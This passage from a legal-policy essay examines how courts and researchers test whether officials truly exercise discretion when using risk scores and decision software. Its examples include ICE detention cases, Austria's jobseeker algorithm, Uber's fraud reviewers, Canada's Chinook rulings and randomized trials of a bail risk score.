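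She might reasonably spend one minute on each of 190 files that look routine and 26 minutes on each of ten doubtful ones, since that could catch more mistakes than an equal split. But if she only glances at the score on the routine files, those 190 decisions would count as solely automated under the ICO's approach. In the UK, the agency could usually still make them if it offered those claimants an explanation and a chance to have someone review the claim properly. In the EU, the decisions would need to fit an exception to Article 22, so the agency has a stronger incentive to insist that she reviewed every file.

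The agency would have to support that claim with evidence. As the CJEU noted in *SCHUFA*, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's basic principles, including lawfulness. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the defendant must prove that the judge improperly relied on a score.

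## Cases in which courts examined what officials did in practice

A benefits agency can say that its caseworker considers every file, but a judge needs evidence of her work to know whether she does. Courts have gone beyond asking whether someone was free to decide differently and examined this kind of evidence in disputes over immigration detention, help for jobseekers, Uber drivers and parole. Some of these cases did not involve software, and the decision-makers did not lose every case.

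### Release rates in *Velesaca*

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone it wants to deport, its officers can often release that person until an immigration judge hears the case. The officers may require a bond, which is money the person loses if they fail to appear. To be released, the person must satisfy the officer that they are not dangerous and will attend their hearings.

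ICE introduced a risk assessment tool for these decisions in 2013. At first it could recommend release, bond or detention, or leave the choice to a supervisor. According to lawyers for detained immigrants, ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the release recommendation in mid-2017. After that, the tool could only recommend detention or pass the case to a supervisor.

Jose Velesaca and Abraham Uzategui, whom ICE was holding without bond, sued in February 2020, alleging that the agency's New York office had secretly adopted a policy of detaining almost everyone it arrested. ICE answered, much as the police had in *Bridges*, that a supervisor made the final decision after using the tool, and that leaving the decision to staff was "the hallmark of a discretionary, individualized decision". It did not argue that a blanket policy would be lawful. The court in *Velesaca v. Decker* therefore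 had to decide the narrow factual question of whether the policy existed (Hellerstein, 2020, *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*).

The main evidence came from ICE's own records, which the plaintiffs had because of a separate lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. David Hausman, a political scientist, compared decisions before and after 6 June 2017:

| People whom ICE released or offered bond | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
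|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the records | 29% (3,946 of 13,532) | Under 2% |
| People the tool rated low for both danger and risk of flight | 47% (409 of 874) | 4% (12 of 322) |

The second row is stronger evidence, because an influx of dangerous people could have lowered the overall release rate but would not explain why officers stopped releasing people whom their own tool rated as low risk. Hellerstein reported these figures but relied mainly on the overall rate, which he described as falling from "upwards of 30%" to around 2 per cent.

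ICE offered several other explanations. A senior official, William Joyce, declared that officers considered each case individually and that most of the people they arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges (2,108 of 2,477 in 2019). Hellerstein replied that this might explain a high detention rate but not a sudden rise, because ICE did not claim that the mix of people it arrested had changed markedly around 2017. Other evidence showed that ICE was arresting more people with no criminal background.

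ICE also said that its staff had begun to depart from the tool's recommendations more often. Hellerstein noted that this did not explain the steep rise in refusals, though a court looking for evidence of discretion might find it reassuring. An office can record many overrides and still release almost nobody. He concluded that ICE "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows".

His method predated risk tools. He cited a 1994 ruling about the Federal Communications Commission, which had used a schedule of fines in more than 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in only eight. He also cited *Damus v. Nielsen* (2018), a case about the temporary release of asylum seekers in which two ICE offices had refused every application over eight months and two others had refused 92 and 98 per cent. The agency had previously granted more than 90 per cent.

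The figures cannot show whether a particular officer weighed a particular case, and they do not prove that changing the tool caused the drop in releases. Managers who wanted more detention might have changed the tool and told staff to detain people at the same time. The figures also do not show that every detention was unjustified. An immigration judge refused Velesaca bond because of his drink-driving record, so a careful ICE officer might have detained him too. But the plaintiffs were asking for individual decisions, and they did not have to show that each would have gone their way.

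Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order based on what the plaintiffs were likely to prove. It barred the New York office from applying stricter release practices than it had used before 6 June 2017. The order did not release anyone, and it excluded people who had already had a bond hearing before an immigration judge. US law prevents courts from reviewing ICE's discretionary decisions in individual cases, so the plaintiffs could succeed only by challenging the policy behind those decisions.

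ICE later settled and agreed to make individual custody decisions, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE*. But changing an agency's practice may be harder than winning an order. The plaintiffs' lawyers had already accused ICE of continuing to use the altered tool despite the injunction, according to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*. In 2025 they alleged that near-total detention had returned. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) summarises their figures for January 2024 to February 2025: one release, no offers of bond and a detention rate of 99.8 per cent.

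### Officers' testimony in *Ramirez*

The plaintiffs in *Ramirez v. ICE* examined more closely how officers made decisions. The case concerned teenagers who had come to the United States without a parent and turned 18 in the care of the health department, which then transferred them to ICE. A 2013 law requires ICE to "consider placement in the least restrictive setting available" after weighing whether the teenager is dangerous or likely to flee. ICE may still choose detention after considering the alternatives.

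Judge Rudolph Contreras held an 18-day trial on whether officers had considered the least restrictive place available. His ruling, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law Concerning Liability* (2020), acknowledges that consideration is "not directly observable", so he looked at the steps officers took. He compared them to a waiter asked for the cheapest bottle of wine, who cannot carry out the request without knowing or checking the prices. Similarly, an officer cannot consider the least restrictive place without finding out which places are available.

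Many officers did not try to find out whether a relative, shelter or group home might take a teenager. In Houston, the two officers who had led this work since 2015 had never looked for one. One of them could not recall any teenager he had not considered a flight risk. Between April 2016 and May 2019, the Houston office detained 515 of the 538 teenagers it processed, or 96 per cent. The San Antonio office had the same number of officers and the same average caseload, but it released nearly everyone.

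### The altered tool and the worksheets

ICE required officers to run its risk tool on every teenager. As in New York, the tool had stopped recommending release in 2017, but headquarters never announced the change. At least two officers learned of it when lawyers questioned them for the case. In its first monthly report to Congress, ICE gave the tool's recommendation as the reason for detaining 46 of 93 teenagers, without mentioning that the tool could no longer recommend release.

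Officers could reject the recommendation. But an officer who believed the tool could recommend either release or detention would naturally read "detain" as a judgement about the individual teenager. An officer who knew the tool could not recommend release would learn much less from the recommendation. Contreras did not find that the tool decided these cases, and officers often gave other reasons, particularly the lack of a "viable" sponsor to take the teenager in. ICE had never defined "viable".

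The agency's main evidence that its officers exercised discretion was a worksheet, introduced in October 2018 after the lawsuit had begun. Officers ticked boxes to record the risks and the alternatives they had considered. ICE told the court that officers were completing a worksheet for every teenager, but the trial revealed serious problems:

- Just before a senior official gave evidence, headquarters asked officers to fill in 17 missing worksheets.
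- An officer in Phoenix changed worksheets at headquarters' request. In one case, a colleague had made the decision about a month earlier. Her changes included turning an answer about flight risk from "no" to "yes".
- ICE later admitted that it had kept no record at all for more than 300 teenagers it had processed since introducing the worksheet.
- On 51.8 per cent of the worksheets that ICE produced, the officer had indicated that they did not consider bond, electronic monitoring or the other forms of release listed.

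Contreras held that even a worksheet completed on time by the right officer would not prove that the officer had considered the alternatives, because an officer can tick a box without thinking. He was equally unpersuaded by officers' testimony that they understood their legal duty, because reciting the rule after preparing with a lawyer did not show what they did at work. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had been far more willing to accept Judge Horne's later account of his own reasoning.

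### The statistical evidence in *Ramirez*

The plaintiffs' statistician, Lenzo, tested whether differences between the teenagers could explain why some offices detained so many more of them. His team read the files and recorded any evidence of danger or flight risk. He then estimated how each factor affected the chance of detention, holding the others constant. Teenagers with evidence of any one risk factor were 12.7 per cent more likely to be detained, but teenagers in Houston were over 90 per cent more likely to be detained than otherwise identical teenagers in San Antonio.

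His analysis depended on some generous assumptions. He treated a shelter as available unless ICE's paperwork gave evidence against it, without checking for empty beds. On that basis, he estimated that 80 per cent of the teenagers ICE detained had somewhere to go and that release to a sponsor would address any risk on record. He also made assumptions that helped ICE, such as counting a minor charge as evidence of danger. ICE's expert, Pan, accepted officers' statements that no viable sponsor existed and put the figure at about 3 per cent. Contreras thought the true figure lay between the two but found Lenzo's approach more reasonable.

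Pan argued that her model predicted officers' decisions better than Contreras's did. He answered with an example about job discrimination. If an employer's forms describe white applicants as qualified and other applicants as unqualified, the forms will predict very accurately whom the employer hires, but a court would not accept them as proof that the employer hired on merit. Similarly, an officer's note that nobody suitable could take a teenager may be an excuse for a detention the officer had already chosen. The same applies to a judge who lists independent reasons for a sentence after seeing a risk score.

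Pan had also looked for other explanations, including offices' caseloads, the teenagers' countries of origin and whether they had lawyers. None correlated significantly with detention, which made Lenzo's evidence more persuasive.

Another part of the statistical evidence is weaker. Contreras noted that immigration judges later released many of the teenagers on bond, and took this as evidence that ICE officers had not properly considered the risks. He gave the figure as 62 per cent, or 446 of 1,342, but 446 is only 33 per cent of 1,342. The higher figure may be the share of those who had a bond hearing, though Contreras does not say so in the opinion. If only a third were released on bond, the disagreement between judges and officers is less striking. The ruling does not depend on it, however, because the testimony and the differences between offices are strong evidence on their own.

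Contreras ruled in July 2020 that ICE had broken the law by failing to consider alternatives as the statute required. He did not decide that any teenager was entitled to a particular placement. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2021) later issued a permanent injunction requiring ICE to follow the statute.

### Employment advisers in Austria

Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) developed an algorithm to estimate how likely jobseekers were to find work. Advisers would use the estimate when placing people in groups with high, medium or low prospects, and the group would affect the help they were offered. The national data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020, before AMS had introduced it nationwide.

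The authority accepted that AMS's internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision, but this did not satisfy it. According to the Supreme Administrative Court's ruling on the case (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), the authority's reasons were that the guidelines did not bind AMS and that nobody outside AMS could check whether advisers followed them. The authority also could not rule out that some advisers would rely on the algorithm alone. It was predicting what advisers might do, since it acted before the system had a long record of use.

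The Federal Administrative Court, a lower court, overturned the prohibition. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside, two weeks after the EU's top court had held in *SCHUFA* that a score can itself be an automated decision. The Austrian judges reasoned that an adviser's power to make the final choice did not settle whether the decision was automated, because the algorithm's estimate might largely determine that choice. They sent the case back for the lower court to examine whether it had. *Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) also discusses the Austrian ruling together with *SCHUFA*.

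Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that AMS won the second time. On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court found no breach of the GDPR and confirmed that advisers had kept full decision-making authority. This finding would not by itself show how often advisers disagreed with the algorithm, because it concerns what they were allowed to do.

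By then it would have been difficult to find out, because AMS had deleted all the system's data in response to the original prohibition and had no plans to revive the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The early intervention protected jobseekers from a system that might have been unlawful, but it also meant no court could compare years of estimates with advisers' decisions, as Hellerstein had done with ICE's records.

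### Uber's reviewers in Krakow

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered similar questions about a private company in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. The company insisted that people had made these decisions, saying that specialist staff in Krakow, Poland, reviewed suspected fraud and that two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account.

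The district court had accepted this account, but the appeal court examined what the reviewers had contributed. Uber had not shown, for instance, what qualifications or knowledge they had, and its messages to the drivers explained very little. The judges concluded that the human intervention was little more than symbolic. They treated the decisions as solely automated under Article 22 and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how its system had reached those decisions.

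The test is useful for public officials too, because it concerns what a reviewer adds to the software's result. Under this test, a second reviewer is no safeguard if both reviewers simply confirm the alert. The test could also apply to the two police officers who act on a live facial recognition alert in the street.

The evidence against Uber was much thinner than in *Ramirez*. The Dutch judges did not hear weeks of testimony from reviewers or compare decisions across offices. Uber lost largely because it described a review process without proving that the reviews were substantive. Its staff may have investigated some drivers carefully, but a company that relies on human review should be able to produce examples of it.

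### Parole practice in *Garner v. Jones*

In 2000, the US Supreme Court explained how someone might challenge a rule whose effect depends on officials' discretion. Robert Jones was serving a life sentence for murder in Georgia when he escaped and killed again. At the time of the second murder, the state's parole board had to reconsider prisoners like him every three years after refusing parole. The board later changed its rules so that it could wait up to eight years.

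Jones argued that applying the new rule to him violated the ban on *ex post facto* laws, which Peugh later invoked against the harsher sentencing guidelines. A longer wait for a hearing does not necessarily mean a longer time in prison, because the board might have refused him at every earlier hearing. The board could also bring a hearing forward if his circumstances changed.

In *Garner v. Jones*, Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that the parole board's discretion did not remove the constitutional protection. If the wording of a new rule does not show a significant risk of longer imprisonment, a prisoner may try to prove the risk with evidence of how the board applies the rule. Jones might, for example, have looked for prisoners who had won parole at a three-year review under the old rule but would have had to wait eight years under the new one.

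This gave Jones a way to make his case, but the Court reversed a ruling in his favour because the court below had not required evidence of what the board did in practice. It also presumed that the board followed its own policies unless someone showed otherwise. Jones complained that he had not had a proper chance to obtain the board's records, without which a prisoner can do little to prove how officials act. The justices left that problem to the lower courts.

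Thirteen years later, Peugh could rely on public sentencing statistics, while a prisoner who challenges a parole board may have to ask the board itself for the evidence to use against it.

### When the law makes practice relevant

In each case, a legal rule gave the judges a reason to examine what officials did in practice. The statute in *Ramirez* required ICE to consider alternatives, so an officer who considered none had broken it, regardless of official policy. In *Velesaca*, both sides accepted that the law required individual decisions. In Austria and the Netherlands, Article 22 made it relevant whether human involvement was substantive. Jones could rely on a constitutional test about the risk of longer imprisonment. A claimant who challenges only the wording of a policy, as Thompson and Carlo did in London, gives a court much less reason to hear evidence about practice.

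The two American detention cases also drew on data about hundreds or thousands of similar decisions, which most people who object to a score or a face match don't have. One officer's decision to detain one person may be reasonable, but when an office detains almost everyone, including people it rates as low risk, the pattern is hard to reconcile with individual judgement. Comparing offices helps in the same way, because a teenager who turns 18 in Houston is no more dangerous for being there than elsewhere.

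Internal instructions can help explain such a pattern. ICE gave its officers a flowchart instructing them to make a custody decision first and then consider alternatives "if appropriate", so an officer who followed it could decide on detention without considering the alternatives. ICE had also changed a column in its monthly records from "Reason for Detention" to "If not detained, reason why?" Contreras thought this shifted the administrative burden to officers who released someone. Officers could still release a teenager, but both documents made detention the easier choice.

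How much evidence a challenger needs may depend heavily on which side has the burden of proof. Uber had to show that its reviewers did meaningful work, and it lost when it could not. The teenagers in *Ramirez* had to prove that ICE had probably failed to consider alternatives, and Osorio must prove that a Kentucky detective relied on a face match alone. The teenagers succeeded with the help of ICE's internal emails, testimony from its officers and a statistical study of its files. Few people challenging a single decision could gather that much evidence.

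## Why courts seldom ask how the official decided

Several long-standing legal rules discourage judges from examining evidence about how officials work, even when a challenger can gather it. The last premise in the case for relying on discretion is that the record would show if an official had merely followed the tool, but even a full record helps only if a judge is willing to look at it. Most of the rules have sensible purposes unrelated to software, but together they can leave a tool's influence unexamined, as a series of Canadian immigration cases shows.

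### The visa officer in *Haghshenas*

In March 2022 an officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused a work permit to Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who wanted to start a business in Canada installing and servicing lifts and escalators. The officer thought his business plan was speculative, partly because it forecast first-year profits of over $540,000 without evidence of any clients. The officer was also not satisfied that he would leave Canada when his permit expired.

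Haghshenas objected to the use of Chinook, software that helps officers process large numbers of applications. He called it artificial intelligence and said nobody had shown it was reliable. Karas and Asadi (2026) report in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* that the immigration department describes the software as an Excel-based tool that displays information from case files and neither makes nor recommends decisions. One part lists applicants' details in columns, and another offers ready-made reasons for refusal that officers can adapt.

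In the Federal Court's *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), Justice Brown answered that a visa officer, not software, had made the decision. He called the use of artificial intelligence irrelevant because his task was to decide whether the process was fair and the decision reasonable. He wrote that holding otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

The officer's role answers the complaint that a machine refused the permit, but not the complaint that a machine shaped what the officer saw. Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision making*, a review from an immigration lawyers' association, notes that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook works and that the government had not rebutted the applicant's claims about it. Brown therefore proceeded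 as if the tool used artificial intelligence, though the department denies that it does.

The refusal itself better supports his conclusion. The officer's notes covered an engineer's salary, warehouse space and a contractor's licence, so somebody had evidently read the business plan. But Haghshenas also complained that the officer had overlooked his earlier trips abroad and the wife and children he was leaving in Iran, and the notes mention neither. Brown replied that the law deems an officer to have considered all the evidence.

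### *Morgan*, *Overton Park* and the presumption of regularity

American courts have a rule against probing an administrator's mental processes. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), livestock market agencies challenged rates fixed by the Secretary of Agriculture. The trial court let their lawyers question the Secretary about how he reached his conclusions, including how thoroughly he had studied the record and what he had discussed with subordinates. The US Supreme Court held this improper because courts and agencies should respect each other's independence. Justice Frankfurter compared the Secretary to a judge, whom the losing side cannot cross-examine about a judgment.

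If courts didn't restrict questions about how officials reach their decisions, anyone unhappy with a decision could summon the official who made it, and staff might stop giving frank advice. But the restriction also excludes questions that could reveal whether the official had just followed a score, such as how much of the file they read.

Thirty years later, the US Supreme Court recognised an exception in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park, Inc. v. Volpe* (1971). The US Secretary of Transportation had approved a motorway through a park in Memphis without making formal findings, although the law protected parks unless there was no feasible and prudent alternative. The justices required a "substantial inquiry" into the decision. A challenger needs a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour to question an official who made findings at the time. Without such findings, questioning may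 be the only way to review the decision effectively. The justices also distrusted explanations written for the lawsuit.

The exception gives officials a good incentive to write down their reasons when they decide. Those who do are largely protected from questions, and software that supplies ready-made reasons makes that protection easy to get.

Courts also presume that officials act properly. In *Overton Park*, the appeal court called this presumption of regularity "a particularly strong one", according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1971). The Supreme Court reversed that court's decision, accepting the presumption but saying it did not excuse a decision from thorough review. In *Daly v. Volpe* (1975), another road dispute, officials had to repeat an environmental study and recommended the same route again. Opponents suspected that the second study was only a formality. The court assumed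 that it was "not a sham" because nobody had shown bad faith, according to a passage reproduced by the legal research company Alexi.

That was reasonable, because someone who reconsiders may well reach the same answer. The presumption also spares officials from proving that they read every page. However, it takes the place of evidence that an official did the work. If an agency keeps no record of how its staff use a tool, a judge who finds no sign of carelessness may be relying on the presumption alone.

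### The burden of proof and harmless error

Bradley cited *State v. Harris* (2010) for Wisconsin's rule requiring clear and convincing evidence that a judge relied on an improper factor. Harris lost his argument that his judge's remarks showed reliance on race and gender. Trial judges explain sentences aloud, often with little preparation, and the rule keeps one clumsy remark from undoing a sentence that rests on proper grounds.

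The clear and convincing standard also leaves many improper sentences in place when judges' remarks are ambiguous. Suppose ten judges say similar things about a defendant's high score, and six of them improperly treat it as determinative. Each defendant can show a 60 per cent chance that the judge did so. That is more likely than not, but it is not clear and convincing, so all ten sentences stand, including the six improper ones.

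A person who proves a mistake may still lose, because under the doctrine of harmless error an appeal court upholds a decision if the mistake did not affect the result. This avoids the expense of a new hearing with the same outcome. Courts can apply the doctrine fairly easily when an official failed to hear someone, because a judge can read the missing submissions and assess whether they would have mattered. Singh (2026), in *Federal Court upholds immigration admissibility referral despite procedural fairness breach*, reports a Canadian case in which the applicants had not received a fair process, but the court found that what they wanted to say would not have changed the decision.

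A risk score poses a harder problem, because the official has already seen it and is usually the only person who can say what effect it had. American appeal courts often accept a trial judge's statement that a miscalculated guidelines range made no difference to the sentence. The *Loomis* judge later said the same of a risk score, with similar effect, although the Wisconsin court found no error to excuse. A judge can therefore settle the case by volunteering an account of how he decided, even though the defendant cannot cross-examine him about it.

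### An open mind in English law

English law forbids officials to "fetter" a discretion, which means closing their minds to the possibility of an exception. The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). The ministry could make grants towards new industrial equipment but had a policy of refusing them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had bought large numbers of gas cylinders at about £20 each. Lord Reid held that a ministry with many similar applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

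On this principle, a caseworker who always follows a score acts unlawfully, even if the agency's manual allows exceptions. But this is hard to prove. Lord Reid was satisfied that officials had carefully considered what British Oxygen had to say, and the company lost. English judges seldom allow cross-examination in judicial review, so they usually accept an official's written statement that they considered the individual case unless documents contradict it. If a claim challenges only the wording of a policy, the court may exclude evidence of how officials apply it, as it did in *Thompson and Carlo*.

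The rule suits published policies better than secret scores. British Oxygen knew about the £25 limit and could argue that it made little sense for a company that bought cylinders in bulk. A person who doesn't know which answers raised their score can't easily tell what new information might persuade an official to depart from it.

### What the later Chinook rulings checked

Fatemah Mehrara made a fettering argument in Canada after an officer using Chinook refused her a permit to study for a master's degree in management. Her lawyers estimated how little time the officer could have spent on her file, and asked the court to stop presuming that officers who use Chinook have considered all the evidence.

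In the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024), Justice Battista called the fettering claim speculative. The time estimate rested on untested assumptions, and the government disputed it. He kept the presumption because officials would otherwise have to analyse every document in their reasons. He also thought an officer's passing thoughts were marginally relevant at most, and that judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to examine notes of those thoughts when the officer had given reasons.

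Mehrara won anyway. The officer could not see why a self-employed woman would want to study. Her application had explained that the pandemic had halted her company's work and that she needed management skills to build a new company. Battista held that the refusal was unreasonable because the officer had not addressed this evidence.

Other Federal Court judges have taken much the same approach. In *Aghaei Khorasgani v. Minister of Immigration Refugees and Citizenship Canada* (2023), Justice Fuhrer followed *Haghshenas* on Chinook but set aside the refusal because the officer had ignored evidence of the applicant's ties to Iran. In *Raja v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), Justice Ahmed upheld the refusal of Afzal Raja, who wanted to open a restaurant in Ontario. The officer had wrongly noted that Raja was not listed as a director of his own company, but Justice Ahmed called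 this a minor error and found no evidence that Chinook had made the process unfair. An officer might make such an error when working from a summary or when reading the original while tired.

In *Khosravi v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), Justice Grammond of the Federal Court came closest to asking how an officer had decided. Kimia Khosravi, an engineer turned tour guide, wanted to study hotel management to open a resort on her family's land. The officer rejected her plan in three stock sentences, one of which called the course redundant. Grammond inferred that the officer "simply did not consider the facts" and had apparently generated the reasons by ticking boxes. He did not know whether the Chinook tool had caused this, but said that using such a tool does not relieve officers of their duty to consider the whole application.

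These judges test indirectly whether the official exercised discretion, by asking whether someone who had properly considered the file could have written those reasons. This can work well when the mistake is visible. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, describes a decision undermined by a citation to something that did not exist. The judge could see that error in the reasons, regardless of how it got there.

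The method will miss an officer who barely looks at a file but picks stock reasons that happen to fit. The notes in *Haghshenas* and *Mehrara* contain the same sentence, including a misplaced full stop after the opening words "Weighing the factors in this application". Busy offices use standard wording, so the sentence could appear whether or not the officer had weighed the factors.

The government deletes everything Chinook generates each day, including officers' working notes, so the records that might settle the matter no longer exist. Battista held that Mehrara did not need this material, because the reasons alone showed the error. But he said that the deletions "may not reflect best practice", particularly where risk indicators are present. These indicators are the closest thing to a risk score in the Chinook cases. A separate program scans applications for patterns associated with past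 fraud and other problems, and warnings can reach the visa officer after other staff have reviewed them. Mehrara's file contained no risk indicators, and the officer testified that she did not know what they were.

In more recent rulings, judges have required "clear evidence" that Chinook made a decision unfair or unreasonable. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), in which the applicant complained that an officer had given her whole family similar reasons. The judge replied that they had submitted the same documents, so different reasons would have been more troubling. Yet Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, observes that applicants often cannot get the information they need to prove a tool's effect. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, describes how much *Mehrara*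 allows them to learn as "not much at all".

### The case for restraint, and where it weakens

Judges have good reasons not to investigate every decision this way. Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog* (2026) reports that the court's immigration cases have more than quadrupled since 2020. Court staff work weekends and holidays to keep up, according to The Canadian Press' *Federal Court staff work weekends, on vacation to keep up with cases* (2026). Mehrara's lawyers filed a 1,105-page expert affidavit about Chinook and related technology, but she won because of a few paragraphs in the officer's notes. The court can review many more refusals by reading officers' reasons than by investigating how they decided. In a pilot project, it decides some study permit cases entirely in writing, as in the Federal Court's *Juarez Lopez v. Minister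 of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025).

Questioning officials might not reveal much either. Introspection is unreliable, so a visa officer in the witness box would probably repeat the reasons in the notes and believe them. This is a strong argument against cross-examining officials about how they decided, but an equally strong one against accepting their assurances about it.

Judicial restraint makes the most sense when one official has decided one case and given specific reasons, especially if the person can apply again, as someone refused a work permit often can. Finality also matters because people need to know when a dispute is over, though a prisoner serving a sentence based on a score has much less reason to value finality.

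The argument is weaker when officials use the same tool in thousands of cases. A court can then learn a good deal from what the screen displayed, which reasons it offered and how often officers departed from them, without asking about anyone's private thoughts. Bellissimo (2026), an immigration lawyer, argues that tools like Chinook structure and filter the information officers receive, so it is no longer enough to point out that a human makes the final decision. Asking what the software displayed interferes far less with an official's independence than the questioning in *Morgan* did.

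The presumption that officials act properly also assumes that lapses are occasional, but a fault in a shared tool can mislead careful and careless officers alike. If a display hid an important document in 1 per cent of 100,000 applications, it would affect 1,000 people. Each might go to court separately and lose for lack of clear evidence that the tool had affected their case. One inquiry into the display would cost less than 1,000 separate reviews and could prevent the same mistake in future applications.

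## What studies show about officials who see scores and matches

A court that reads one official's reasons can rarely tell whether a tool changed the decision. Researchers can compare thousands of decisions, and in two American trials they withheld the score for some of them. Their work tests the second premise of the argument for relying on discretion, that officials weigh other material, and the third, that they can recognise a wrong output and reject it. Officials can err by following a bad recommendation or by rejecting a good one. People who sue over a score or a match usually complain of the first mistake, but research on bail has found many examples of the second.

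### Two trials that hid the score in some cases

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether the person can go free on a signed promise to return or must first deposit money. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal record to score the risk of a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent arrest, and it comes with a recommendation. From 2017 to 2019, researchers had a PSA calculated for every case but let commissioners see it in only about half, chosen effectively at random.

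Commissioners did not have to follow the recommendation, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early paper on the trial, reports that besides the recommendation, they always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes told them about the person's job and family. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data.

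Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on a larger trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. Utah judges make this decision from a file on a screen, without a hearing, so neither the defendant nor a lawyer can point out a mistake. Both papers compare the officials' decisions with the PSA's recommendation, including in the cases where the official never saw it:

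| Official's decision | Dane County, PSA hidden | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| More lenient than the recommendation | 21% | 17% | 5% | 6% |
| Harsher than the recommendation | 9% | 7% | 53% | 46% |

To measure how much the PSA influences officials, researchers need to compare decisions made with it to decisions by similar officials who did not see it. A high rate of agreement can mean that officials would have reached the same decisions without the tool. In Dane County, commissioners agreed with the PSA three-quarters of the time when they saw it and 70 per cent of the time when they did not. In Utah, judges who saw the PSA rejected it in more than half of cases, but seeing it still raised agreement by about six percentage points.

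Six points is a net figure, so if the PSA pushed some officials away from its recommendation, it changed more decisions than the figure shows. The trials cannot show which defendants got a different result because of the PSA, and the officials may not know either.

Overrides also affected defendants differently in the two places. In Dane County, the PSA was usually harsher than the commissioners, so commissioners who rejected it mostly spared people cash bail. In Utah, judges who saw a recommendation to release someone without bail still demanded cash about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent when they did not see it. Most of the Utah judges who rejected the recommendation made things worse for the defendant, although courts tend to describe the power to reject a score as protection for the person scored.

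### Whether seeing the score reduced mistakes

A bail official can err by releasing someone who then misses court or commits an offence, or by demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well without it. The second mistake is hard to count because nobody can observe what a person held on cash bail would have done if released on a promise.

Random assignment can get around this problem. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people contain the same unknown number who would offend if released on a promise. Officials without the score release 700 people from the first group, of whom 100 offend. Officials with the score release 720 from the second, of whom 105 offend. The officials with the score therefore wrongly released five more people and wrongly refused release to 15 fewer, although the total number of mistakes in each group remains unknown.

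Ben-Michael and colleagues used this reasoning and found no such improvement in Dane County. Seeing the PSA did not significantly change the rate of mistakes for any of the three risks, and commissioners did not become noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) summarises an earlier analysis of the trial, in which seeing the PSA made decisions more lenient for women but barely changed them for men.

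If the PSA had made the decisions without the commissioners, more people would have faced cash bail unnecessarily, especially non-white arrestees. This is some of the best evidence for the third premise, because officials who were free to reject the tool avoided many of its mistakes. However, they avoided mistakes just as well when they had not seen the score, so the result supports letting people decide more than it supports giving them the score.

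An accurate score can also be a poor reason for bail, because the PSA predicts what a person will do if released without bail, not whether bail would change that. Imai and colleagues distinguish defendants who wouldn't offend either way, those whom cash bail would stop from offending, those whom it would cause to offend, and those who would offend regardless. Two defendants with the same score may belong to different groups, so a judge who releases a high scorer without bail may have decided correctly even if that person offends again.

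For the same reason, Imai and colleagues do not reach a single conclusion about the Utah judges. The PSA made them more lenient, so the case for showing it to them is generally stronger the more harmful one considers cash bail. How harmful it is depends partly on values, which a larger trial could not settle.

### The quality of overrides

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied what happens when judges reject a tool's advice. They used bail decisions by about 60 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges received a report with risk scores, a recommendation and other details, such as the charges and whether the defendant was homeless.

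These judges rejected the tool's recommendation in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the people it recommended releasing and released more than half of those it recommended detaining. Because the tool recommended release for about 84 per cent of defendants, the overrides led to detention about as often as to release.

The law required the judges to release most people while keeping missed court dates and new arrests to a minimum. To test how well the judges did this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 800 of 1,000 defendants, the researchers estimated what would have happened if the judge had released the 800 with the lowest scores. This way, a judge did not look worse merely for releasing more people.

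Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, the misconduct rate among people released was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm, or about 19 more people for every 800 released.

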